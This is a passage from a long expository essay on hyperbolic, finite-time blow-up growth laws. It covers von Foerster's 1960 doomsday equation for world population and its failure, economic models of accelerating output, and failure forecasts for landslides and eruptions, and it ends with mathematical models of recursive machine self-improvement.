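Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. In the logistic model, each additional animal lowers the growth rate a little, until births only just replace deaths and the population levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles behave roughly like this. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted the model for creatures that can do little except compete, but they thought people were different, because people communicate. Communication lets people form coalitions, and in the language of game theory a large enough coalition is a single player whose opponent is nature. If bigger coalitions play better, a larger population will have a higher growth rate. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote this as

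(dN/dt)/N = a0N^(1/k)

where N is the population and a0 and k are constants. This is the power law with ε = 1/k, and its solution is a hyperbola, N = K/(t* − t)^k.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t in calendar years. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The stated error was 5.5 years either way on the date and 0.009 on the exponent. An exponent of 0.99 makes ε about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to the population.

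The choice of November 13 was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at the Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that it was von Foerster's birthday. After rounding, the fitted value of 2026.87 could mean any day from November 12 to 16, and the stated error allows any date from 2021 to 2032.

If ε is exactly 1, the next doubling always takes half the time left. In the 1960 paper's general formula, the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the time left, which gives a factor of 0.503 for k = 0.99. The paper prints 0.445, which must be a slip. With 67 years left in 1960, the correct doubling time is 34 years, but the printed factor gives 30. With either factor, the doubling time would have shrunk to roughly five years by 2016 and roughly six months by the end of 2025, as Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't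 end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was remarkably stable. They wrote that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years. As a share of the time remaining until the date, the errors shrink much less, from about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about 15% for Napoleon and the paper itself. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from being closer to the date. The three rulers' forecasts are also hypothetical, since nobody at Charlemagne's court had an estimate of world population.

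They were also confident because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, a figure that is correct if years are counted from the birth of Christ. In terms of population, the law had to keep holding from 2.9 billion people to infinity, which is the range the integral test depends on.

Extrapolated backwards, the equation gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a solitary "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presents this extrapolation as entertainment. It adds that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back, so it does not treat the law as timeless.

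### When the law failed

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in the letters pages of *Science*, but its equation predicted population well for three decades. *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026) reports that it beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 article, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway from publication to doomsday, the population was still slightly ahead of the formula.

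The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Doomsday equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1995 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

Accounts differ on when the equation began to fail. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that the divergence was evident from the late 1970s. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) finds that the type of growth changed around 1970, possibly because of better education worldwide.

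Most of the disagreement disappears when population size and growth rate are considered separately. The equation's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, then declined and fell below the equation's rate in the mid-1970s. By then the population was more than 10% above the curve, and it stayed above the curve for almost 20 more years. Someone who checked only the total in 1990 would therefore have concluded that the equation still held, about 15 years after growth had fallen below the equation's rate.

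A forecaster could also have recalculated the date as new figures arrived. Under the power law, the time left is always 1/(εg), so if the law held, every calculation would give the same date. With ε = 1.01 and the actual growth rates, a calculation made in 1965 gives about 2012, one made in 2000 gives about 2073, and one made in 2025 gives about 2140. The time left therefore grew from about 47 years in 1965 to about 115 years in 2025.

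Doubling times also show that population growth fell behind the equation. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that the population took more than 300 years to double to one billion in 1805, 121 years to reach two billion in 1926, and 48 years to reach four billion in 1974. The equation requires each doubling to take about half as long as the one before, so the population should have reached eight billion about 24 years after 1974, but it took 48 years.

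About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

### Smaller families

The cause was the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, with better medicine, sanitation and food. Birth rates follow, often decades later, and until they do the population grows unusually fast. Much of the world was at this stage in 1960, which is why population rose above the hyperbolic equation's predictions before falling below them.

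Then people chose to have fewer children. According to Hart, the average fell from five per woman in 1960 to 2.2 now, and annual births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people. The best current projections show the population peaking at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis suggesting that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, the number of births per woman that would keep the population constant in the long run.

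This was a regime change, which the 1960 fit could not rule out, however precise it was. The excess exponent ε was near 1, far above its critical value of zero, so an error of 0.05 in ε moves a date 67 years away by only about three years. Measurements of dark energy allow for the possibility that a Big Rip never happens, but no power law fitted to the population data came close to allowing for no blow-up.

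The date was somewhat less certain than the paper's margin of 5.5 years suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the equation, suggests another reasonable fit with k = 1.17, which makes ε about 0.85 and puts doomsday around 2100. On that curve, the population grows only 0.8% a year in 1958, less than half the actual rate, so the curve fits the long history but fits the last few decades before 1958 poorly. Whether this fit is acceptable depends on how much weight recent growth deserves.

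Even if nobody had wanted a smaller family, human biology would have stopped the population from following the equation. The fastest-growing communities on record, such as the Hutterites of North America in the early twentieth century, have grown by about 4% a year. The equation's growth rate passes 4% in 2002, when it gives a population of about 7.5 billion. From then on, women would have had to bear more children than almost any group ever has. The equation eventually requires the population to double in six months, which is impossible because pregnancy lasts nine months. It therefore had to fail no later than about a quarter of a century before the date when it gives an infinite population.

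Von Foerster and his co-authors probably did not mean the date as a forecast. The paper's subtitle makes it conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level, and calculates that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. In 1962 the authors answered their critics in an article whose title distinguished "projections" from "forecasts".

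The anniversary revived the argument about what von Foerster's paper was intended to do. The economist Javier Birchenall wrote a retrospective for *Science*, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with bringing out the paper's innovation in modelling, its early success and its eventual failure, but objects that he overlooks the joke. Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to predict such a system with a model whose rules never change, and to urge people to act before finite resources regulated the population for them. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, also reads the paper as cybernetics, but finds it unclear whether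 its authors had birth control or coercion in mind.

Rocha's reading fits the paper's closing pages. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families is a fair description of the equation, which has no term for choice. The fall in births after 1960 was also not much like the work of a peoplo-stat, a control mechanism that would have brought births down to the replacement level and held them there. Parents who decided against a third child were seldom aiming for a particular world population, and if the analysis that IFLScience reports is right, births have now fallen below the replacement level.

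One of von Foerster's correspondents came closer than the equation did to predicting what happened to population growth. In November 1960 a woman from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*, wrote to him about unwanted pregnancies, including her own. If women could have only the children they wanted, she wrote, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". MacEachern found the letter in von Foerster's archive.

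### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues guessed that cooperation makes large populations grow faster, but they had no economic theory of how. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His theory combines Thomas Malthus's idea that food supply limits population with the newer idea that every person has a small chance of inventing something everybody can use.

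Suppose that output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = Ap^α

where α is less than one, because adding people to the same land brings diminishing returns. Output per person is then Ap^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. In a Malthusian world people have more surviving children whenever they can feed them, so the population rises until output per person is back at subsistence. It follows that p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If 1 − α is one third, for instance, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people.

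Inventions close the loop. If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, whatever the size of the population, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = γp

Here γ is a constant. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, this gives

dp/dt = (γ/(1−α)) p²

which is the power law with ε = 1, almost exactly the value of 1.01 in the doomsday equation. Neither half of the loop would blow up by itself. With technology fixed the population settles at a constant level, and with population fixed technology grows exponentially.

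The loop also holds if ideas get much harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of technology halves the rate of progress a given population can achieve. If 1 − α is again one third, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. The larger population multiplies the rate of progress by eight and the added difficulty halves it, so the growth rate rises fourfold for an eightfold rise in population, and ε is two thirds. It stays well above zero because better technology feeds so many more potential inventors.

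Kremer tested the theory in two ways. First, using population estimates reaching back a million years, he found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population through most of history, until recent decades. Second, he compared five regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out long before. This order matches the theory's prediction, but five cases make a small sample, and the regions differed in many ways besides size, including the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

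Kremer's fuller model allows for the demographic transition. The population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per person rises above subsistence. At low incomes, a rise in income brings more surviving children, but at high incomes it brings fewer. A large population still helps invention in the model, but more invention no longer produces a larger population. The acceleration of growth therefore ends because of the high incomes it produced. Economists who expect the acceleration to return usually look to AI as a substitute for the missing human researchers.

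### Hyperbolas fitted to world output

In the Malthusian era, output and population rose together, so if one grew hyperbolically, the other did too. Output later grew faster than population, and several researchers have fitted blow-up models directly to output.

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) found that world population and economic and financial indices were all consistent with a singularity at the same time, 2052 give or take ten years. They argue that population, capital and technology feed one another, so the three together can blow up even if none would alone, as in Kremer's loop. Their curves also contain log-periodic oscillations, which are swings that get shorter as the critical date approaches.

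They interpreted the 2052 singularity as a transition to a qualitatively new kind of behaviour, smoothed out by the finite size of the world, and did not expect anything to become infinite. They thought that humanity might already have entered this transition. This was a sensible interpretation, because population growth had been slowing for 30 years. The date is less trustworthy. It is 25 years later than the one from 1960, a gap several times the error that von Foerster and colleagues had stated, and a hyperbola fitted to a slowing series will keep producing later dates. The oscillations also add adjustable parameters, which make a good fit easier to obtain and therefore less informative.

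David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He built randomness into growth itself, so that a plague or a run of good harvests changes the level from which all later growth proceeds. Earlier fits treated history as a smooth curve with measurement errors scattered around it, and so did not account for one century's departure from the trend carrying over into the next. Roodman's model also produces a distribution of possible futures.

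Fitting the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 gave an ε of about 0.55, which means each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%. This is lower than the figure for population partly because output has grown more than population, and a faster-growing measure of the same process has a smaller excess exponent. Output became infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, and the blow-up dates were spread over several decades around that year.

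Recent growth fits this model badly. Without the random shocks, an ε of 0.55 and a blow-up in 2047 imply that the world economy grew by about 6.5% in 2019, but it actually grew by about 3%. Starting from 3%, the same ε puts the blow-up around 2080, and even that date assumes that growth will start accelerating again, which it has not done since the middle of the twentieth century. Roodman pointed out the misfit and did not present 2047 as a literal forecast. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than it appears from a century of steady growth in rich countries. When he added natural resource depletion, the model could produce a collapse instead of an explosion.

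### Phases or a single curve

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides much the same history into three phases, hunting, farming and industry, each with roughly exponential growth. In this account, growth accelerated between phases rather than continuously. In each phase, world output multiplied by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as in the phase before. Over the whole period, growth that speeds up in steps like this looks similar to hyperbolic growth.

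Unlike Roodman's model, Hanson's does not imply a date of infinite output, because ε is zero within each of its phases. The steadier growth of recent decades is what one would expect in the middle of an industrial phase, but it fits Roodman's model poorly. If another phase began and followed the precedent, however, the economy would double in days or weeks instead of years. Hanson called this a weak suggestion, and it rests on only two earlier transitions.

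*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) falls between these two on population. It confirms the hyperbolic pattern that von Foerster and colleagues found, but divides the whole history into four stages, each with its own equation, and predicts that population will peak and then decline.

Choosing between a curve and a staircase requires knowing whether growth sped up within the farming era, but the population figures for that era are very poor. Johansen and Sornette put the population of two thousand years ago at about 300 million, while the doomsday equation gives 95 million. One estimate that far from the curve would have pushed the typical deviation well above 7%, so the early figures in the 1960 paper must have been much lower than 300 million. This difference affects the exponent. If the blow-up date stays at 2026.87 and the curve has to pass through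 300 million in year 0 and 2.9 billion in 1958, k is about 0.67 and ε is about 1.5. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* reports that later fits have given values of k between 0.7 and 1.

Estimates of early output are even less reliable, because nobody recorded incomes. The economist Bradford DeLong, whose series Hanson used, inferred early income per person from the speed of population growth, on the Malthusian assumption that better-fed people have more surviving children. For most of history, such a series combines a population estimate with a theory, so it can't be independent evidence for that theory.

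In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates from before about 1500 are too unreliable to establish a steady acceleration, and that a few separate jumps, above all the Industrial Revolution, explain the record at least as well. The figures for the last few centuries are much more reliable, and growth undoubtedly accelerated up to the 1960s. But a single jump in the growth rate would also look like acceleration over so short a period.

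## Landslides and eruptions forecast from accelerating movement

Forecasters have had only one famous blow-up date to check for world population, but many more for landslides and eruptions. A rock slope often creeps downhill faster and faster for weeks or months before it collapses, and small earthquakes often become more frequent before an eruption. Since the 1980s, geologists have fitted a blow-up law to records of these changes and compared the predicted date with what happened.

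### The inverse-rate plot

In 1985 the Japanese landslide researcher Fukuzono published a law based on laboratory slopes of soil that collapsed under artificial rain. Three years later the geologist Barry Voight extended it to volcanoes and other materials under stress. The law is

dv/dt = Kv^α

where v is the rate of movement, or the number of earthquakes a day, and K and α are constants. This is the power law again, with v as the growing quantity and ε = α − 1, so the critical value is α = 1. According to Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, observed values of α lie between 1 and 2. Forecasters usually assume 2, which makes ε equal to 1, almost exactly its value in the doomsday equation for population. The inverse of the rate, 1/v, then falls in a straight line, and the forecast is the date on which that line reaches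 zero. This is the failure forecast method, which landslide specialists usually call the inverse velocity method.

Hillsides never reach the infinite speed that the law predicts. In *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides*, Helmstetter, Sornette and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point where slow creep gives way to free sliding and the law stops applying. That transition is the event people want to forecast.

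The readings in the table are invented and follow the law exactly, with α = 2 and failure on day 20. The last column shows the forecast from a least-squares line through all the readings so far if the newest one is 10% too low.

| Day | Speed (mm a day) | Inverse speed (days per mm) | Forecast if this reading is 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.100 | none yet |
| 4 | 12.5 | 0.080 | day 36 |
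| 8 | 16.7 | 0.060 | day 23.7 |
| 12 | 25 | 0.040 | day 21.2 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.020 | day 20.4 |

The inverse speed falls by 0.020 every four days, so from day 16 it takes four more days to reach zero. A 10% error in the newest reading moves the forecast date by 16 days on day 4, but only about nine hours on day 16.

The time left also depends on the exponent α. On day 12 the speed is rising by 12.5% a day, which leaves eight days if α is 2, 16 days if it is 1.5, and 80 days if it is 1.1.

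### Why the line reaches zero too early

Bell and colleagues found that the usual way of fitting the line biases the forecast date. Least squares assumes that errors scatter evenly above and below the line, but taking reciprocals makes them lopsided. Suppose the true rate is 2 a day, and the instrument reads 1 half the time and 3 the other half. The reciprocals are 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67, although the true reciprocal is 0.5. At a rate of 20, the same errors barely change the average. Noise therefore raises the early, slow end of the plot but barely moves the late end, so the line is too steep and reaches zero too soon.

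To measure the bias, Bell and colleagues simulated 200 records of slowly deforming rock that all failed on day 1,000. In the last third of the period, the standard method forecast failure too early in every record. They then fitted a curve to the rates themselves, using a statistical model suited to the kind of error in the data. They tested both methods on another 1,000 simulations, making forecasts on days 750, 850 and 950. The scatter in both methods' forecasts shrank as failure approached, but only the new method had an average error close to zero.

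The new method also did better on real data from sandstone blocks loaded in a laboratory and from the earthquakes before Mount Etna's September 1989 eruption. Both methods gave dates for the Etna eruption that were too early, and the standard method routinely gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made.

### Eruption forecasts before and after the event

Bell and colleagues took the exponent from an analysis of the complete record, which a forecaster working in real time does not have. Their follow-up, *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013), measures how much knowing the exponent helps, using simulated 500-day sequences in which the law held exactly and the only difficulty was the randomness of individual earthquakes. With 25 days to go, a tenth of the forecasts were off by more than 8 days when the exponent was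 known, and by more than 18 days when it also had to be estimated.

These figures are a best case, and the simulations still produced false alarms. Real eruptions departed systematically from the law, and their forecasts were worse than those in the simulations, especially in the final days before an eruption, when the method should work best.

Forecasts can also be far too late. In one case in *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (2018), the average forecast made 20 days before the eruption was 90 days late, with an uncertainty range 473 days wide, mostly on the late side. A few nearly flat lines give very remote dates, which make the average later.

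An alarm can be useful even if it doesn't predict the date of an event. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, counted daily earthquakes at a volcano, averaged them over five days and declared a five-day alarm when the average was high. This caught 65% of eruptions with alarms in force less than 20% of the time. Random alarms covering the same amount of time would have caught about 20%, so the counts had predictive value, but many of the alarms were false.

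### Scores from slopes that collapsed

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test on landslides in *Online accelerating precursor identification and dynamic probabilistic prediction for rock slope failures*. They collected data on 73 rock slope failures and used 70 to measure the errors of the straight-line forecast at successive stages of acceleration. They judged the stage by an exponent m, which is 1 when a slope moves at a constant speed and increases as the slope accelerates more sharply.

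| Data used up to | Average delay of failure after the forecast date (days) | Standard deviation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1.5 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| m = 2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| m = 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| last reading | 1.0 | 1.4 |

On average the forecasts were too early at every stage, which is the safe direction and the one Bell's group would expect.

Cabrejo-Liévano (2013), in *Analysis of failures in open pit mines and consideration of the uncertainty*, found the opposite, that a mine wall was more likely to collapse before the forecast time than after it. Cabrejo-Liévano, who worked for a maker of slope-monitoring radar, replayed 74 collapses and made each forecast from the data available while there was still time to evacuate. One plausible reason for the result is that walls always fail at a finite speed, before the line reaches zero. Half of the high walls collapsed without exceeding about 50 millimetres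 an hour.

The other is smoothing. Engineers average the speed over a period to reduce noise, but an accelerating slope's average speed is lower than its current speed. In the invented example, four-day averages would put the failure on about day 21.8 instead of day 20, even with perfect readings. At the mines, one in twenty high-wall collapses came more than 8.5 hours before the predicted time when Cabrejo-Liévano used one-hour averages, and more than 21 hours before it with 24-hour averages.

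Both collections contain only slopes that collapsed, so they can't provide a rate of false alarms. Published successes have the same limitation. Rose and Hungr's *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, for example, reports three large mine failures that were forecast between two weeks and three months ahead. Counting false alarms requires monitoring slopes through accelerations that don't end in collapse.

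### Sixteen alarms at Veslemannen

Norwegian authorities did this at Veslemannen, a steep patch of broken rock high above the Romsdalen valley. *Movements, failure and climatic control of the Veslemannen rockslide, Western Norway* (Kristensen, Czekirda and colleagues, 2021) describes five years of continuous radar monitoring. Each year the rock began to creep in June, sped up until about October and almost stopped when the ground froze. Its speed peaked 2 to 12 hours after heavy rain, probably because water pressure in the sliding zones made them slip more easily.

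The authorities used speed thresholds to decide when to evacuate the houses below. They raised the alert to red, the level that requires evacuation, 16 times. The slope slowed again after the first 15 red alerts, but after the last, on 5 September 2019, 54,000 cubic metres of rock came down. Kristensen and colleagues call this Norway's first forecast rock fall.

The inverse velocity plot was of little use at first, because the method assumes that outside forces stay constant and every downpour broke that assumption. In the final phase, it helped to forecast the time of failure. Many of the earlier alerts were reasonable precautions, since a red alert meant only that a collapse was possible. But residents had to leave 16 times for one collapse, and Kristensen and colleagues stress that keeping residents' trust depended on explaining the difference between warning that a collapse was possible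 and forecasting when it would happen.

A statistical test may reduce such alarms. In *Dragon-king detection for real-time forecast of catastrophic rock slope failures* (2023), Lei, Sornette and colleagues look for speeds too extreme to belong to a slope's ordinary fluctuations. On a set of past cases that includes Veslemannen, they report considerably fewer false alarms than with speed thresholds.

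### Accelerations that faded

La Clapière, a large unstable slope in the French Alps, sped up for decades, then slowed without collapsing. Helmstetter and colleagues compared it with Vajont in the Italian Alps, where about 270 million cubic metres of rock slid into a reservoir in October 1963 after 70 days of recorded acceleration. The slide sent a wave over the dam that destroyed villages in the valley below.

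They modelled each slope as a block on an incline, with a friction law that other researchers had measured in the laboratory. Faster sliding increases friction directly, but sliding also wears away the contacts between the surfaces, which reduces it. If the effect of wear is stronger, the block can run away, and its speed follows the law with α = 2. If the direct effect of speed is stronger, the block can still accelerate for a long time before settling at a constant speed, so its inverse velocity falls at first, then levels off above zero. Vajont fitted the runaway case and La Clapière the stable one.

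This gives the law a physical basis and explains why some accelerations fade. It is less useful for forecasting, because Helmstetter and colleagues classified the two slopes when they already knew what had happened to each, and speed can rise steadily in both cases.

The Vajont slope had also accelerated before, when engineers filled the reservoir, and slowed when they lowered the water. Chen and colleagues calculate that m reached 7.7 during the first of these episodes. They count any value above 3 as strongly unstable, yet the slope did not collapse until the third episode. *Towards Landslide Predictions* tested several methods on the Vajont data as if in real time, and their forecasts came within a few days of the true date only in the last 20 days before the collapse.

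### Smoothing, updating and forecast windows

Practitioners rarely rely on a single line. Cabrejo-Liévano recommends using several averaging periods, because long ones reveal a trend early and short ones give a more accurate date near the end. The mine should then evacuate people well before the forecast time, for example 8.5 hours ahead for a high wall with one-hour averages.

*When is a rock slope going to fail?* describes a program that automates much of this forecasting. The program waits until it detects a sustained acceleration, calculates the time left using several averaging periods, and shows the result as a band that is wide at first and narrows towards failure. The work began because people kept asking when the Hochvogel, an Alpine summit split by a wide crack, would collapse. The paper gives no date because the summit has not yet shown a sustained acceleration.

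Updating a forecast is difficult because keeping every old reading may hide a change in the trend, but restarting the line too often leaves little data. Chen and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for breaks in the inverse velocity and checks whether the slope is still accelerating after each one. They also add the errors of past forecasts to the uncertainty of the fit, which widens the forecast window and makes it more likely to include the true date. According to *Towards Landslide Predictions*, the newest points tend to dominate fits to blow-up laws and pull the forecast towards the present.

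Even a forecast that gives a range of dates can fail, as one did at the Swiss village of Brienz/Brinzauls. In September 2022 experts gave a 60% chance that the rock above the village would slide faster and shed more stones, a 30% chance that it would become a moderately rapid debris slide and a 10% chance that it would become a very rapid avalanche. By May 2023 the rock was moving more than 10 centimetres a day. On 9 May the authorities forecast that up to two million cubic metres would fall or slide within seven to 24 days, Swissinfo reported, and they had evacuated the village by 12 May. The rock was still in place when that period ended on 2 June.

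*Summary of the 15 June 2023 Brienz/Brinzauls rockslide collapse* (Loew, Huwiler and colleagues, 2023), written partly by members of the monitoring team, explains that Voight's law did not fit the movement from May onwards. The exponent α kept changing, so the team had to keep revising the forecast date. A later study found a likely cause of the delay. *The Brienz/Brinzauls talus brake* (idw, 2026) reports that the rock was pushing into an old heap of debris at its foot, which slowed it for a few days until a new sliding surface formed lower down. The rock then sped up again, and the cycle repeated. Each new surface was a small regime change, and Robert Kenner, who led the study, told News.at that exact forecasts were therefore hardly possible (*Warum der Schweizer Bergsturz von Brienz später kam als erwartet*, 2026).

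On 15 June the western part of the rock broke away from the rest and accelerated to up to 80 metres a day. It collapsed shortly before midnight, 13 days after the forecast window ended. The debris stopped 35 metres from the school in the village, which had been empty for five weeks.

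## Machines that design faster machines

Computer designers try to make machines faster, whereas populations and rock slopes speed up without anyone intending it. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord points out that the idea depends on each system in turn building a better successor.

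### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Twenty years later, the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff showed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that such a loop could grow hyperbolically. He started from the trend of the time, in which the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the pace of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists at work. Once machines can do the scientists' job, money spent on machines enlarges the research workforce. A larger workforce makes computing cheaper more quickly, so the same money buys more machines.

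Let c be the size of the community, people and machines together, as a multiple of its size at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the yearly spending on machines. Then

dc/dt = Rx

(dx/dt)/x = ac

where a is 0.173 a year, the value that makes x double every four years while c is 1. An R of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community. Together the two equations give

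dc/dt = (a/2)(c² − 1) + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates, so the excess exponent ε is 1, as in Kremer's model of population. For any positive R, c then becomes infinite on a definite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.6 years away if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

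Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the world's computer scientists. By 2025, the price of all 10,000 would fall from 100 billion dollars to 100 million. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives an R of 0.1 and puts the infinity around 2036, provided that somebody has discovered how to make the hardware think. That would require a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff estimated would take one to 50 years to develop.

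Solomonoff did not expect the infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted instead that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

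Ord gives a simpler version of the model. Researchers run on the computers they improve, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

### How little speed-up is enough

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec derived a similar loop from a different assumption. He supposed that each unit added to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor, so that speed is e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. If computers do all the work, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and dW/dt = e^W. Speed then follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), in units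 where the process starts at t = 0 and speed becomes infinite at t = 1.

A later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), replaced this with the power law dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1. Here ε is 1/n and the solution becomes infinite at t = n, so an exponent barely above 1 is enough for finite-time blow-up, though the blow-up comes much later.

According to Ord, Moravec also found that the machines need not improve exponentially from one generation to the next. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design the second, and a machine twice as fast does the same job in half the time. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times are 24 months, 12, 8, 6 and so on. Their total grows without limit, but slowly. The first thousand generations take 15 years and the first million take 29. If the nth generation is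 n² times as fast, the design times are 24 months, 6, 2.7, 1.5 and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. The tenth generation is then 100 times as fast as the first, compared with 512 times if speed doubled every generation.

The threshold for blow-up lies just above n, at n log n log log n and so on. The integral test gives the same narrow gap between exponential growth and blow-up.

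### Improvement in steps

Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations treat improvement as continuous, but when an AI system discovers a better training method, capability does not rise until somebody uses the method to train a new system. Ord therefore models capability, A, as rising in steps. Each cycle of the feedback loop takes a certain time, called the generation time, and adds some amount to A, which stays constant between steps.

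Ord proves that A blows up exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum. The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite sum, A never passes a certain level, however many steps there are. But if infinitely many steps finish by some date and the improvements add up to infinity, A has passed every finite level by then.

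Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other, as two examples from Ord show. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n of the time of the first loop, and every loop multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, the first three loops raise it to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth raises it to a number with 620 digits. Yet A never blows up, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. In the second example, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first loop, slightly less than in the first example, and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite total, about 100.6 times the length of the first loop, and A is infinite by then.

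The same pair shows why we shouldn't read too much into the theorem, since the system that never blows up would be much more worrying to live with. After about two lengths of the first loop, it has reached its 620-digit number. By then the system that will blow up has added only about 2 to its starting value, and it takes about 64 lengths to add 100.

A fixed delay prevents blow-up in smooth growth for much the same reason. Suppose the speed of growth depends on the level of A one generation time T ago:

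dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

During any period of length T, the right-hand side depends only on levels that A reached before the period began. Those levels are finite, so A gains a finite amount and is still finite when the next period starts. Only finitely many such periods precede any date, so A is finite at every date. The argument needs all of the feedback to be delayed, so it does not cover Ichida's fading-memory systems.

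Growth can be extremely fast without blowing up in finite time. If A starts at 1 and follows the smooth equation dA/dt = A², with time in months, it becomes infinite after one month. If A instead gains A² in a single step each month, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes ten trillion in the sixth month. A then grows roughly as a double exponential but stays finite on every date.

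In that example, the doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at one month. Ord warns against confusing the two. A doubling time that approaches zero shows that growth is super-exponential, but in a model with steps, blow-up requires the generation time to approach zero.

### A floor of one month

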